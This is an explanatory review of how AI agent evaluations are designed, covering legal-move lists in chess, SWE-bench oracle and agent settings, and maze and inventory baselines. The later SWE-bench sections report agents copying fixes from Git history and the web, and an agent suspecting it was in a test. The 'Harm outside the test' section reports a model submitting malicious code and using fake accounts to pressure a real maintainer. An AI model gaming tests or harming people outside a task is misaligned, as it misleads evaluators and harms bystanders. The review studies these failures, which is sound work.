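In chess, evaluators can score legality and quality separately, because engines can rate every legal move. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a move in each of 1,000 positions, with and without a list of legal moves. A "top move" is one of the three best according to Stockfish, a very strong engine. The table gives percentages of all positions, for conditions in which the models could reason before moving.

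| Player | Legal, with list | Legal, without | Top move, with list | Top move, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 100 | – | 14.8 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5 | 71.6 | 25.9 | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 82.5 | 32.7 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 | 85.5 | 37.6 | 40.5 |
| o3 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 58.7 | 62.0 |

Qwen3-8B is the clearest example of a list of legal moves making up for a model's ignorance of the rules without improving its strategy. With the list, nearly all its moves were legal, but they were no better than random ones. OpenAI's o3 hardly needed the list.

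GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 found top moves slightly more often without the list. Liu and colleagues suggest in an appendix that a list can make models think less. Of GPT-4.1's legal moves, 41% were top moves without the list, compared with 27% with it. This may be partly because positions where legal moves are easy to find are also easier to play well.

Liu and colleagues also had models play full games against each other. They gave most of the models the list of legal moves, because they found that the models couldn't play effectively without it. Five models played both with and without the list under otherwise equal conditions, and their ratings were about 40 to 200 points higher with it. The uncertainty in each rating is around 100 points or more, so only the larger gains are much evidence that the list helped.

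In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), a model plays chess against an opponent that moves randomly. On each turn, the model can ask for the board or the list of legal moves, or make a move. It loses the game if it fails three times in a row to give a valid reply, or if it uses up ten exchanges without moving. The benchmark also has a public leaderboard.

Kolasani and colleagues varied these rules for two models at low reasoning effort. Each score is an average over 30 games, with a win counted as 100 and a draw as 50.

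| Condition | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Legal moves always shown | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Legal moves on request, board in compact notation | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| No legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |

Kolasani and colleagues report that o4-mini scored higher without the list of legal moves (86.7) than with it (73.3). However, according to their appendix, the games without the list also used the compact notation, which by itself raised o4-mini's score to 95. When both conditions used that notation, removing the list lowered o4-mini's score by about 8 points and Grok 3 Mini's by about 27. With 30 games per condition, o4-mini's drop could easily be due to chance.

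In the first two rows, o4-mini scored 20 points higher when it received the list automatically than when it could request the same list. An evaluation that offers a list on request therefore also tests how well the model uses the tool.

Even with access to legal moves, 29 models without special training in reasoning won an average of only 0.7% of their games against the random opponent. On average, they lost 72% of their games because they failed to reply properly or to make a move in time. GPT-4o never lost that way, but it drew 90% of its games because it seldom managed to checkmate the random opponent.

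Models may need the list even more during training. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters made no meaningful progress in chess training unless the prompt listed the legal moves. Such training can also leave a model dependent on the list. After Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chess with the legal moves listed, it chose top moves in 40% of positions with the list and 20% without it.

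### Asking models to write the list

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested whether models can list the legal moves themselves. They gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logical language and asked for every legal action in a given position. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, got the list exactly right in 83.9% of cases. It did better at working out the position that follows from a given move, which it got exactly right in 95.6% of cases.

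In chess, the share of the model's lists that were exactly right fell to 15%, far below the 85.5% of positions in which the same model found a legal move in Liu and colleagues' test. The tests used different descriptions of the game, but we would expect a gap because a player needs only one legal move, while a complete list must get every move right. A chess position often has around 30 legal moves. A model that identifies each one correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 30 right only 40% of the time.

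Some errors came from rules that depend on other rules. In one game, players can move only in four directions, but models also proposed diagonal moves. The rule about moving refers to neighbouring squares, and a separate rule defines which squares count as neighbours.

### What a legal list leaves to the agent

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses a player that picks at random from a list of legal moves as a baseline for knowing the rules without having any strategy. In the positions that Liu and colleagues used, this player found one of the three best moves 14.8% of the time. If an oracle listed only those three moves, the same player would find one every time. A list of legal moves thus removes the need to know the rules but still tests whether an agent can choose a good move, whereas an oracle list like CRAFT's removes much of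 that choice as well.

Part of playing a text adventure is discovering the rules, so a list of legal moves can give away the solution to a puzzle. Yao and colleagues describe a room in Zork with a trophy case, a door that is nailed shut and a large rug. The right command is "move rug", which uncovers a trap door. With a list, the player only has to recognise this command among the others, as in a multiple-choice test, instead of thinking of it unaided.

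The player can also learn from what the list leaves out. If it has no command for opening the nailed door, the player can stop trying to open it. Some of the models that Cui and colleagues tested spent many turns on a door in Zork after they had found another way in. If "unlock chest with key" appears just after the player picks up a key, the player knows what the key is for.

The list can include objects the player hasn't seen. When Jericho takes its objects from the game's internal record, a command may name an object that the description leaves out, as long as the game accepts commands about it. Taking objects only from the text avoids this.

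A list of legal chess moves can reveal a winning move through its notation, even though chess has no hidden objects. In standard algebraic notation, a move that gives checkmate normally ends in "#", so an agent could win by looking for that symbol. Kolasani and colleagues use a notation that avoids this by recording only the squares a piece moves from and to, along with any promotion.

For text adventures, a list of command templates is a reasonable compromise between listing every legal move and listing none. A template such as "move ___" is the same in every room, so it shows the player how to phrase a command without hinting that a particular object, such as a rug, is worth moving.

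## SWE-bench: supplying the right files or letting the agent search

Evaluators can't list every legal move in software repair, because a programmer can change any line of any file to anything, but they can show a model where to look. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) did this by giving models exactly the files that programmers had changed to fix real bugs. A year later, a model that had to search for the files itself, but could also run the code, did at least as well.

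### The task

Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on the code-sharing site GitHub. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. It must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The evaluators apply the patch and run the project's tests, including hidden ones that came with the real fix. The tests for the bug must pass, and the tests for features that already worked must still pass.

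On average, the projects contain about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the real fix changes 33 lines in 1.7 files. The models of 2023 could not read a whole project at once, so the evaluators had to choose which files to show them.

### Text search and the oracle condition

One way to choose files was BM25, a text search that ranks them by how well their words match those of the issue. With room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search found every file changed by the real fix in about 40% of tasks and none of them in almost half.

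In the "oracle" condition, the model instead received the files that the real fix had changed. Picking one file out of 3,000 takes about 11.6 bits of information. This oracle supplies a location rather than a move, so the model still has to find the faulty lines and write the repair. Jimenez and colleagues call the condition less realistic, since an engineer may not know in advance which files need to change. They add that these files may not contain everything needed to understand the bug.

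A third condition revealed more about the solution by showing only the lines that the real fix had changed, with 15 lines on either side. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, including results for Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model that the researchers added later.

| Model | Text search | Oracle files | Oracle excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 1.09 |
| SWE-Llama 13B | 0.70 | 3.97 | – |
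| Claude 2 | 1.96 | 4.80 | 5.93 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79 | – | 9.39 |

Claude 2 solved more than twice as many tasks when given the right files, so finding them was an obstacle. Even with those files, it failed on over 95% of tasks.

The oracle also left out a lot of irrelevant text. When the researchers raised the limit for text search from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the search found more of the right files, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. Some of the oracle's benefit may therefore come from leaving out the wrong files.

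SWE-Llama's gain is harder to interpret because Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the model on oracle files, which trained it to edit every file it received. This hurts its performance when the files come from a search and most of them need no changes.

### SWE-agent

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) lets the model choose its own actions. The agent starts with the issue but no preselected files. It can search the project, open a file in a 100-line window, replace a range of lines and run programs. It can also explore by trying a change and then undoing it.

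Claude 3 Opus is the best model for comparing the conditions, since it took the full benchmark in three of them.

| Condition | How the model gets the code | Can it run code and revise? | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | The search selects files | No | 3.79% |
| Oracle excerpts | The evaluators show the lines to change | No | 9.39% |
| SWE-agent | The model searches for it | Yes | 10.46% |

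The agent solved about 25 more tasks than the same model did with oracle excerpts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even a tie would be striking, because the excerpts already showed where to make the repair.

GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of tasks as an agent and 1.31% with text search. A GPT-4 model, possibly an earlier version, solved 3.40% with oracle excerpts.

The agent also used more computation. Claude 3 Opus cost an average of $2.59 per solved task as an agent, compared with $0.25 for a single reply after a text search.

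Letting GPT-4 Turbo act freely accounted for only part of its improvement. On a subset of 300 tasks, it solved 2.67% with text search, 11.00% as an agent with an ordinary Linux command line, and 18.00% with SWE-agent's special commands. A badly designed command could lower the score. When the search tool showed results one at a time, the agent tended to go through all of them and use up its budget, and it solved 12.0% of tasks, compared with 15.7% without a special search tool.

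### How free action can make up for missing files

One failure in the oracle condition shows the disadvantage of being unable to run code. Sphinx, a documentation generator, formatted a section called "Other Parameters" incorrectly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama received the right file and edited the right function, but its change made Sphinx behave as if the setting were always on. The patch therefore failed a test with the setting off.

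An agent with free action could handle the same bug like this:

1. It writes a short script that generates documentation with the setting on, and runs it to see the wrong output.
2. It searches for the function that formats "Other Parameters". It also reads the function for ordinary parameters, which checks the setting first.
3. It edits the faulty function.
4. It runs the script with the setting on and then off. The second run shows that the edit has broken something.
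5. It adds the missing check, runs both cases again and submits the repair.

SWE-agent usually began by reproducing the bug or searching for its source. From the fifth turn on, it most often edited files or ran Python.

Running the code, like using a simulation tool, gives the agent feedback that it can't get from reading the code. The feedback doesn't reveal the hidden tests, so the agent still has to decide what correct behaviour is and think of cases to try.

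The agent can also read files that the oracle leaves out. The oracle supplies only the files that programmers changed, but they sometimes had to read others. Suppose a bug comes from calling a function with its arguments in the wrong order. The fix changes only the file with the call, but the correct order appears in the file that defines the function. An agent can open that second file, whereas a model given only the oracle's file has to guess the order.

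Finally, the agent can correct its errors, whereas a model that gets only one reply can fail a task because of a formatting slip. With oracle excerpts, Claude 3 Opus produced a patch that could be applied to the code on only 48% of tasks, and it solved about a fifth of those. If its other patches had been usable and equally good, it would have solved about 20% of all tasks. That estimate is probably too high because the tasks where it failed to produce a usable patch may also have been harder to solve, as with the misrecognised utterances in the translation experiment.

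SWE-agent avoids malformed patches by editing the files directly, and its editor rejects changes with serious syntax errors. GPT-4 Turbo made at least one failed edit in 51.7% of its runs, but it recovered more often than not. Removing the syntax check lowered its score on the 300-task subset from 18.0% to 15.0%.

### Why the oracle score is not a ceiling

A model with the right files can be expected to do better than the same model without them only if everything else stays equal. In SWE-bench, the oracle condition supplied the location of the bug but also limited the model to one reply, with no way to test it. The score measures what the model can do with that help under that limit, so it is not an upper bound on the model's ability.

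To measure how much an agent loses by having to find the files, evaluators could compare two agents that can search, edit and run code, giving the oracle files to only one. The difference in performance would come from having to find the files, apart from any effect of the extra text. Neither paper reports this comparison.

Newer benchmarks still combine the two changes. *SWE-Opt* (2026), which tests whether models can make software run faster, uses oracle files and text search alongside a setting for agents. The two settings differ both in how the model gets its context and in what form its answer must take, so a higher score in one doesn't show which difference caused it.

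### The benchmark in late 2026

The early success rates are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. By February 2026, the best score on it was 80.9%.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark that month and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue. If all 82 tasks were impossible to solve fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%.

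Models could sometimes solve such tasks from memory. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to add a parameter that the issue didn't clearly ask for. Its reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce the real fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks.

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) reports that models were six times better at finding the edited files on this benchmark than on comparison tasks, even with too little information to work out the answer. A model that has memorized which files changed already has what the oracle would supply, so the gap between its oracle and search scores no longer measures how well it searches.

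Passing the tests is also a lower standard than writing an acceptable fix. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review patches that had passed, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers.

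### Answers in the repository and on the web

An agent that can explore may find the answer during the test, even if it never saw the answer in training. In 2025, researchers discovered that SWE-bench agents could read later fixes in a project's Git history, which stores past versions of the code. The evaluators had set the code back to the version before the fix, but some later versions were still in the history, so an agent could list them, find the fix and copy it.

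This gives away far more than the oracle files do. The oracle shows which files to change, while the history contains the finished repair.

The problem continued on newer benchmarks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A language model read 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro and was not told which runs had succeeded. It classified 63% of the successful runs as ones where the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it searched the project's history.

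Cursor then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point.

If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieval, it had looked up the answer on about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer do this, so it could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Some of the fall may also come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own benchmark built from private code, but its own model's score fell the most.

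An agent that explores can also discover that it is in a test. In one task based on a bug from 2019, an agent tried to reproduce the bug with a copy of the program already installed on the machine, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

### Harm outside the test

An agent with internet access can affect people outside the evaluation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access, partly so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and turned off safeguards that normally block dangerous uses.

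According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports nine such runs, out of the model's 43. In the most serious case, which AISI (2026) described again in October, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

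Errors in some task prompts had led agents to believe they couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. This can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people online, an instruction AISI had not thought necessary for models with alignment training.

The agent may also have believed that the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Confusion about the test is therefore not enough to excuse the behaviour.

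A narrow action space prevents this kind of harm. CRAFT's Builder can do nothing worse than misplace a block. But the purpose of AISI's test was to learn what a determined attacker could do with the model, and a list of approved moves would have prevented that too.

### Closed environments and transcript review

Evaluators can remove leaked answers and still let the agent act freely. SWE-bench's maintainers now delete future versions of the project from the history that comes with each task. Cursor replaces the history with a single version and restores the original only for scoring. It also blocks all internet access except to sites that distribute software packages, because the agent could otherwise download the project again with its history.

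Such an environment still lets the agent search, edit and run code, which were the advantages of free action in SWE-agent, but it changes the test. Jain notes that some evaluations are meant to measure how well an agent uses the resources around a real project, and there the history and the web may be part of the task.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them. AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

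Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet.

Reviewers can catch what the environment fails to prevent, but they have to know which transcripts to read. Anthropic found three of the four cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of a connection. It found all four cases again and no others as serious.

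The reasoning in a transcript can also mislead a reviewer. If an agent writes that its targets are simulated, its attack may look like a harmless part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure.

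## The Collaboration Gap and STOCKTAKE: isolating failures without restricting action

Evaluators can also trace failures by comparing an agent's results with a baseline, without supplying moves or restricting the agent's choices. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025; conference version 2026) compares how well language models solve mazes alone and with a partner. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) compares an agent that manages an importer's stock with a program that makes the same kinds of decisions from the same information.

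### Mazes for one agent and for two

Each maze is a 6×6 grid in which about 30% of the cells are walls. The shortest route from start to goal takes 7 to 9 steps on average. Models faced the mazes in three conditions:

- **Full map:** one agent sees the whole maze.
- **Split map, alone:** one agent gets two copies of the map, each with about half the cells hidden. Together, the copies show every cell.
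- **Split map, in a pair:** two agents get one copy each and have to talk.

An agent working alone writes a complete route and can revise it once. A pair makes one move at a time, and a move counts as soon as both agents agree to it. Stepping into a wall ends the game. The agents have 50 turns and can write whatever they like, except that they must use a set phrase to announce that they have reached the goal.

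Every wall appears on at least one agent's map, so a pair walks into a wall only if an agent misreads its own map or the two agents use the same coordinates for different cells. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave coordinates as row and then column, while the second gave the column first. Neither noticed the difference, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. The second agent warned of a wall at (1,2), meaning the cell below the start. The first took this to mean the cell to the right, which was open, and the two agreed to move down, into the wall.

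### Grading a free conversation

A program can't easily extract moves from an unstructured conversation, so Davidson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read each transcript, list the moves both agents had agreed on and identify the coordinate system the agents used. A program then checked these moves against the maze under many possible coordinate systems to give the agents the most favourable reading.

The main score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and *b* is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. A pair that gets stuck two steps from the goal of an eight-step maze scores 0.75. The score is negative when the agents end up farther from the goal than they started.

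The grading was less reliable for pairs than for single agents. After GPT-4.1 graded the transcripts, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded a sample of them. Agreement among the three on whether the agents had succeeded was 0.91 for single agents and 0.77 for pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. At least one of the two new graders disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 29% of the pair games it had counted as successes, but on only 5% of those it had counted as failures.

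The program that processed the moves also mishandled some behaviour. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore, which lowered their score even though the rules don't clearly forbid it.

### The drop from solo to pair

Nearly all 32 models did reliably worse with a copy of themselves than alone. The paper shows the solo scores only in a chart, where half of the models score close to perfect with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when they received the same map in two halves. The table gives results for selected pairs.

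| Model, paired with its own copy | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 84% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1 mini can solve these mazes alone, but pairs of GPT-4.1 mini agents almost never reached the goal. The average score understates this failure because it includes credit for partial progress.

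GPT-5 had almost no gap. Its few recorded failures were processing errors, and its pairs did nearly as well on 10×10 mazes. The gap is therefore a weakness of particular models, and current ones may not have it. Current models do find small mazes easy to solve alone. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), GPT 5.6 Sol solved all 50 of its mazes.

### What the solo baseline rules out

A model that does well with the full map can read a maze and find a route, so its failures when working in a pair have another cause. If it also does well with the split map, it can combine two partial maps when it sees both.

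Communication accounts for only part of the remaining drop. An agent in a pair has to describe its map, understand its partner's description and decide whom to believe when the two disagree. It also has to keep track of its position over many turns, and it can't revise a route after committing to a step. A model could be bad at moving one step at a time even without a partner, as in Su and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi experiment. Evaluators could test this by giving one agent both half-maps and making it commit to one move per turn.

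The prompt may also contribute. It tells agents in every condition that the game is timed and that they should hurry. A single agent can hurry without losing information, but paired agents may skip exchanging maps. Many of the smaller models never shared their maps and instead asked about one cell at a time.

Long conversations are a less likely explanation. Games usually ended within 20 to 40 messages of under 100 tokens each, and failures rarely came from running out of turns.

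### Which agent starts

When a strong model played with a weak one, the result often depended on which of them wrote the first message.

| Pair | Solved, stronger model first | Solved, weaker model first |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini and GPT-4.1 mini | 63% | 18% |
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 31% |
| Grok 3 Mini and GPT-4.1 | 69% | 49% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% | 36% |

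The margin of error is roughly 5 to 14 points for each figure, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The opening messages suggest a reason. o3 typically began by writing out its whole map, with numbered rows and columns, and asking for the missing cells. GPT-4.1 mini explained the symbols and asked what its partner could see near the start. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a step or two ahead. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to write short messages, which could explain why letting it go first didn't help.

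Davidson and colleagues tested the effect of the opening message. They let o3 write one message to a weaker model and then replaced o3 with a second copy of that weaker model. The message substantially improved the result, though it couldn't have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half the map. When two weak models started and o3 replaced one of them later, the improvement was smaller the longer the weak models had already talked.

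Like the oracle experiments, this experiment replaces one component with a better one, but the replacement comes from another model with no access to the answer. It shows that a poor opening caused some of the failures, which comparing solo and paired play can't show by itself.

### A reference player without privileged information

In STOCKTAKE, the agent works alone, so it has no partner's messages to misunderstand. It orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep the total cost low. Shipping a unit by sea costs about $4 and takes three weeks, flying it in costs $15 and takes one week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Every unit in stock or in transit costs another dollar a week.

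Hidden problems can develop in six areas: demand, the supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality and the Suez Canal. The agent sees only symptoms, such as longer waits at the port. It must write a rationale before each order. It can also lock in a freight price, inspect a delivery or pay for a report on the canal or the supplier.

A random seed fixes every disruption and reading for all 26 weeks in advance, so the hidden conditions don't depend on what the agent does, and different players can face the same events.

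One of these players is a program that Deb and Krishnan call a fair oracle. Unlike CRAFT's oracle, it doesn't know the hidden state and gives the agent no help. Each week it does the following:

1. It updates the probability of each hidden condition from the same readings that the agent receives.
2. It samples about 200 possible futures from these probabilities.
3. It tries a short menu of orders and countermeasures on every sampled future.
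4. It carries out the option with the lowest expected cost.

For example, traffic through the canal drops in the same way during a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure. When the canal is in its warning state, a closure has a 50% chance of starting that week, and a false alarm has a 20% chance. So after a sudden drop, the program calculates the probability of a real closure as 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%.

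Deb and Krishnan call the program fair because a reference player that knew about the closure would always beat the agent partly through better information. Its lead would reflect both the agent's missing information and its poor actions.

They score the agent as

skill = (*C*_base − *C*_agent) / (*C*_base − *C*_oracle),

where each *C* is a total cost. *C*_base comes from a simple rule that ignores all the symptoms and orders enough each week to bring stock, including units in transit, up to about 93 units. In one game the rule spent $9,101, the oracle $6,932 on average and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Sonnet's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

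### What fairness leaves out

A fair oracle removes differences in what the players observe, but an agent can still draw worse conclusions from the same observations. So a low skill score alone doesn't show that the agent acted badly on correct beliefs, although the paper sometimes presents it that way.

Deb and Krishnan also acknowledge that only the oracle has the simulation's true parameters, such as the 50% and 20% in the canal example. The agent learns only that a closure and a false alarm look identical for a week, so it can't calculate the 71%. It also isn't given the average length of port congestion, about five weeks, which matters when it has to decide whether to wait or keep ordering.

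Agents can also outperform the oracle, because it chooses among only three order sizes while they can order any number of units up to 100. They beat its average cost in 33 of the 196 runs with a usable score.

### Separating stated beliefs from actions

To find out what the agents believed, Deb and Krishnan had GPT-5 mini read each week's rationale, without access to the hidden state, and list the areas the agent described as current problems. They counted a disruption as detected if the agent named it at any point after it began. Each model played 50 games once, with 283 disruptions in total.

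| Model | Disruptions detected | Average skill | Games cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models named disruptions in less than half a week on average, and the two with negative skill were the fastest. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models differ in how they act on what they have identified.

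In individual games, a correct diagnosis could still lead to a bad decision. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed congestion building at the port in week 16 and skipped its sea order, hoping that conditions would ease. By week 22 it had run out of stock, but it ordered nothing because it counted 104 units stuck in transit as several weeks of supply. DeepSeek overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It locked in freight prices for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 units when 117 were already on the way. Together, those units would cover nearly ten weeks of normal demand.

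But the difference that Deb and Krishnan acknowledge could also explain Sonnet's mistake. An agent that doesn't know how long congestion usually lasts may wait too long even if it reasons well.

The detection rates are also incomplete, because no metric penalises false alarms. An agent that listed all six problems every week would detect every disruption immediately. Grok and DeepSeek may have detected disruptions quickly because they raised more alarms, and false alarms could also have made them overspend. Without a count of false alarms, the similar detection rates don't show that the four models understood the situation equally well.

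Deb and Krishnan also report that agents ran out of stock in 24% to 34% of the weeks when they had correctly named a problem, depending on the model. The rate was 11% to 19% in weeks when they missed the problem, presumably because serious problems are easier to notice. Grok had the lowest rate after a correct diagnosis but still had negative skill, since an agent can avoid empty shelves by paying far too much for protection. The stockout rate is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent acts.

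### Measuring exploration from actions alone

An evaluation that gives the agent good moves can't measure exploration, because the agent never has to search for them.

A list of untried options can change how an agent explores, even if it doesn't identify the good ones. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) asked five models to find the best candidate using a limited number of noisy laboratory measurements. Three used most of their measurements on candidates they had already tested. When these three received a list of untried candidates, they re-tested less, and two of them made much better final choices on real protein data.

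*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim et al., 2026) measures exploration in a game with no such help. The agent walks through an unknown grid in search of tasks. Some tasks have prerequisites, so the agent may find a task, have to complete others elsewhere and then return. The tasks have random names such as "D7UX", so the agent can't infer their order from general knowledge. The prompt lists the legal directions at every step but doesn't indicate which are useful.

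Park and colleagues look for moves that no reasonable strategy would include, rather than comparing the agent with one ideal route. A task is ready if the agent has found it and has since met its requirements. Exploitation means using what the agent already knows, here by returning to a ready task.

| Situation | Useful destinations | A bad move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Unvisited cells | Exploration error |
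| The final task is ready | The final task | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, no unvisited cells remain | Ready tasks | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, unvisited cells remain | Either | Both |

A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. This rule alone would miss an agent that paces up and down a corridor with unvisited cells at both ends, since every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore add a staleness score for the path since the agent last made progress:

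*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*.

Here *c* is the number of loops the agent has closed, *e* counts every use of a connection between two cells after the second use, and *n* counts every visit to a cell after the second visit. When there are several useful destinations, a move that raises *S* is also an error. For example, if an agent starts in the middle of the corridor and steps right, back, left and back again, the last step is an error because it is the agent's third visit to the middle cell.

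### What exploration errors reveal

Across 13 models, the exploration error rate, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, while the exploitation error rate accounted for 0.6%. The game's design partly explains this, as Park and colleagues point out, because an agent can't complete tasks it never finds. The result doesn't show that exploration matters this much in other kinds of work.

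The metric can also distinguish agents with the same score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every game, but Gemini kept visiting new cells on its way to a known goal, while Claude preferred familiar ones even when the two routes were equally long.

Many of the exploration errors that Park and colleagues measured were failures to keep track of the map, rather than poor judgement about where to look. The researchers gave two models a running summary of the cells they had visited, the open cells they had not, and the tasks that were ready, all of which the agents could have worked out from their own history. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 52% to 89%. Gemini's exploration error rate fell from 0.172 to 0.030. The metric identifies wasted moves, but the researchers needed this intervention to find out why the agents made them.

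Instructions also affected success rates. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 80% of games when prompted to prioritise exploration and in 50% when prompted to prioritise exploitation.

Other researchers measure exploration separately by standardising what happens afterwards. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents first explore an environment without a task, and a fixed small model then attempts the task with what they found, so any difference in its success comes from the exploration. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) instead calculates the best result possible with the information the agent has gathered. In one example, an agent falls 12 points short of the optimum, three because of what it failed to discover and nine because it failed to use what it knew. As in STOCKTAKE, the program that calculates the ideal result never helps the agent.

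### Free action compared with supplied moves

These designs let evaluators see mistakes that a list of good moves would prevent. A maze pair restricted to verified moves could never agree to walk into a wall, and STOCKTAKE's agents could not have overreacted to a closed canal if an oracle had limited their orders. The evaluators also give the agents no answers, so the agents' successes need no correction for leaked information.

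Leaving actions unrestricted makes the evidence about causes less direct. In CRAFT, evaluators can check on every turn whether the Builder chose an oracle move. The maze comparison gives only an average difference between playing alone and in pairs, so finding out why a particular pair failed still means reading the transcripts, which requires language models as graders. The freer the agents are, the more likely they are to do something the graders or the scoring program can't handle.

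Suitable baselines are also hard to build. Davidson and colleagues needed a task that one agent can do alone. Deb and Krishnan needed a simulation with known probabilities in which the agent's actions don't affect the hidden events. A fair oracle for CRAFT's Builder would have to work from the Directors' messages, so it would need to understand ordinary language as well as an ideal listener.

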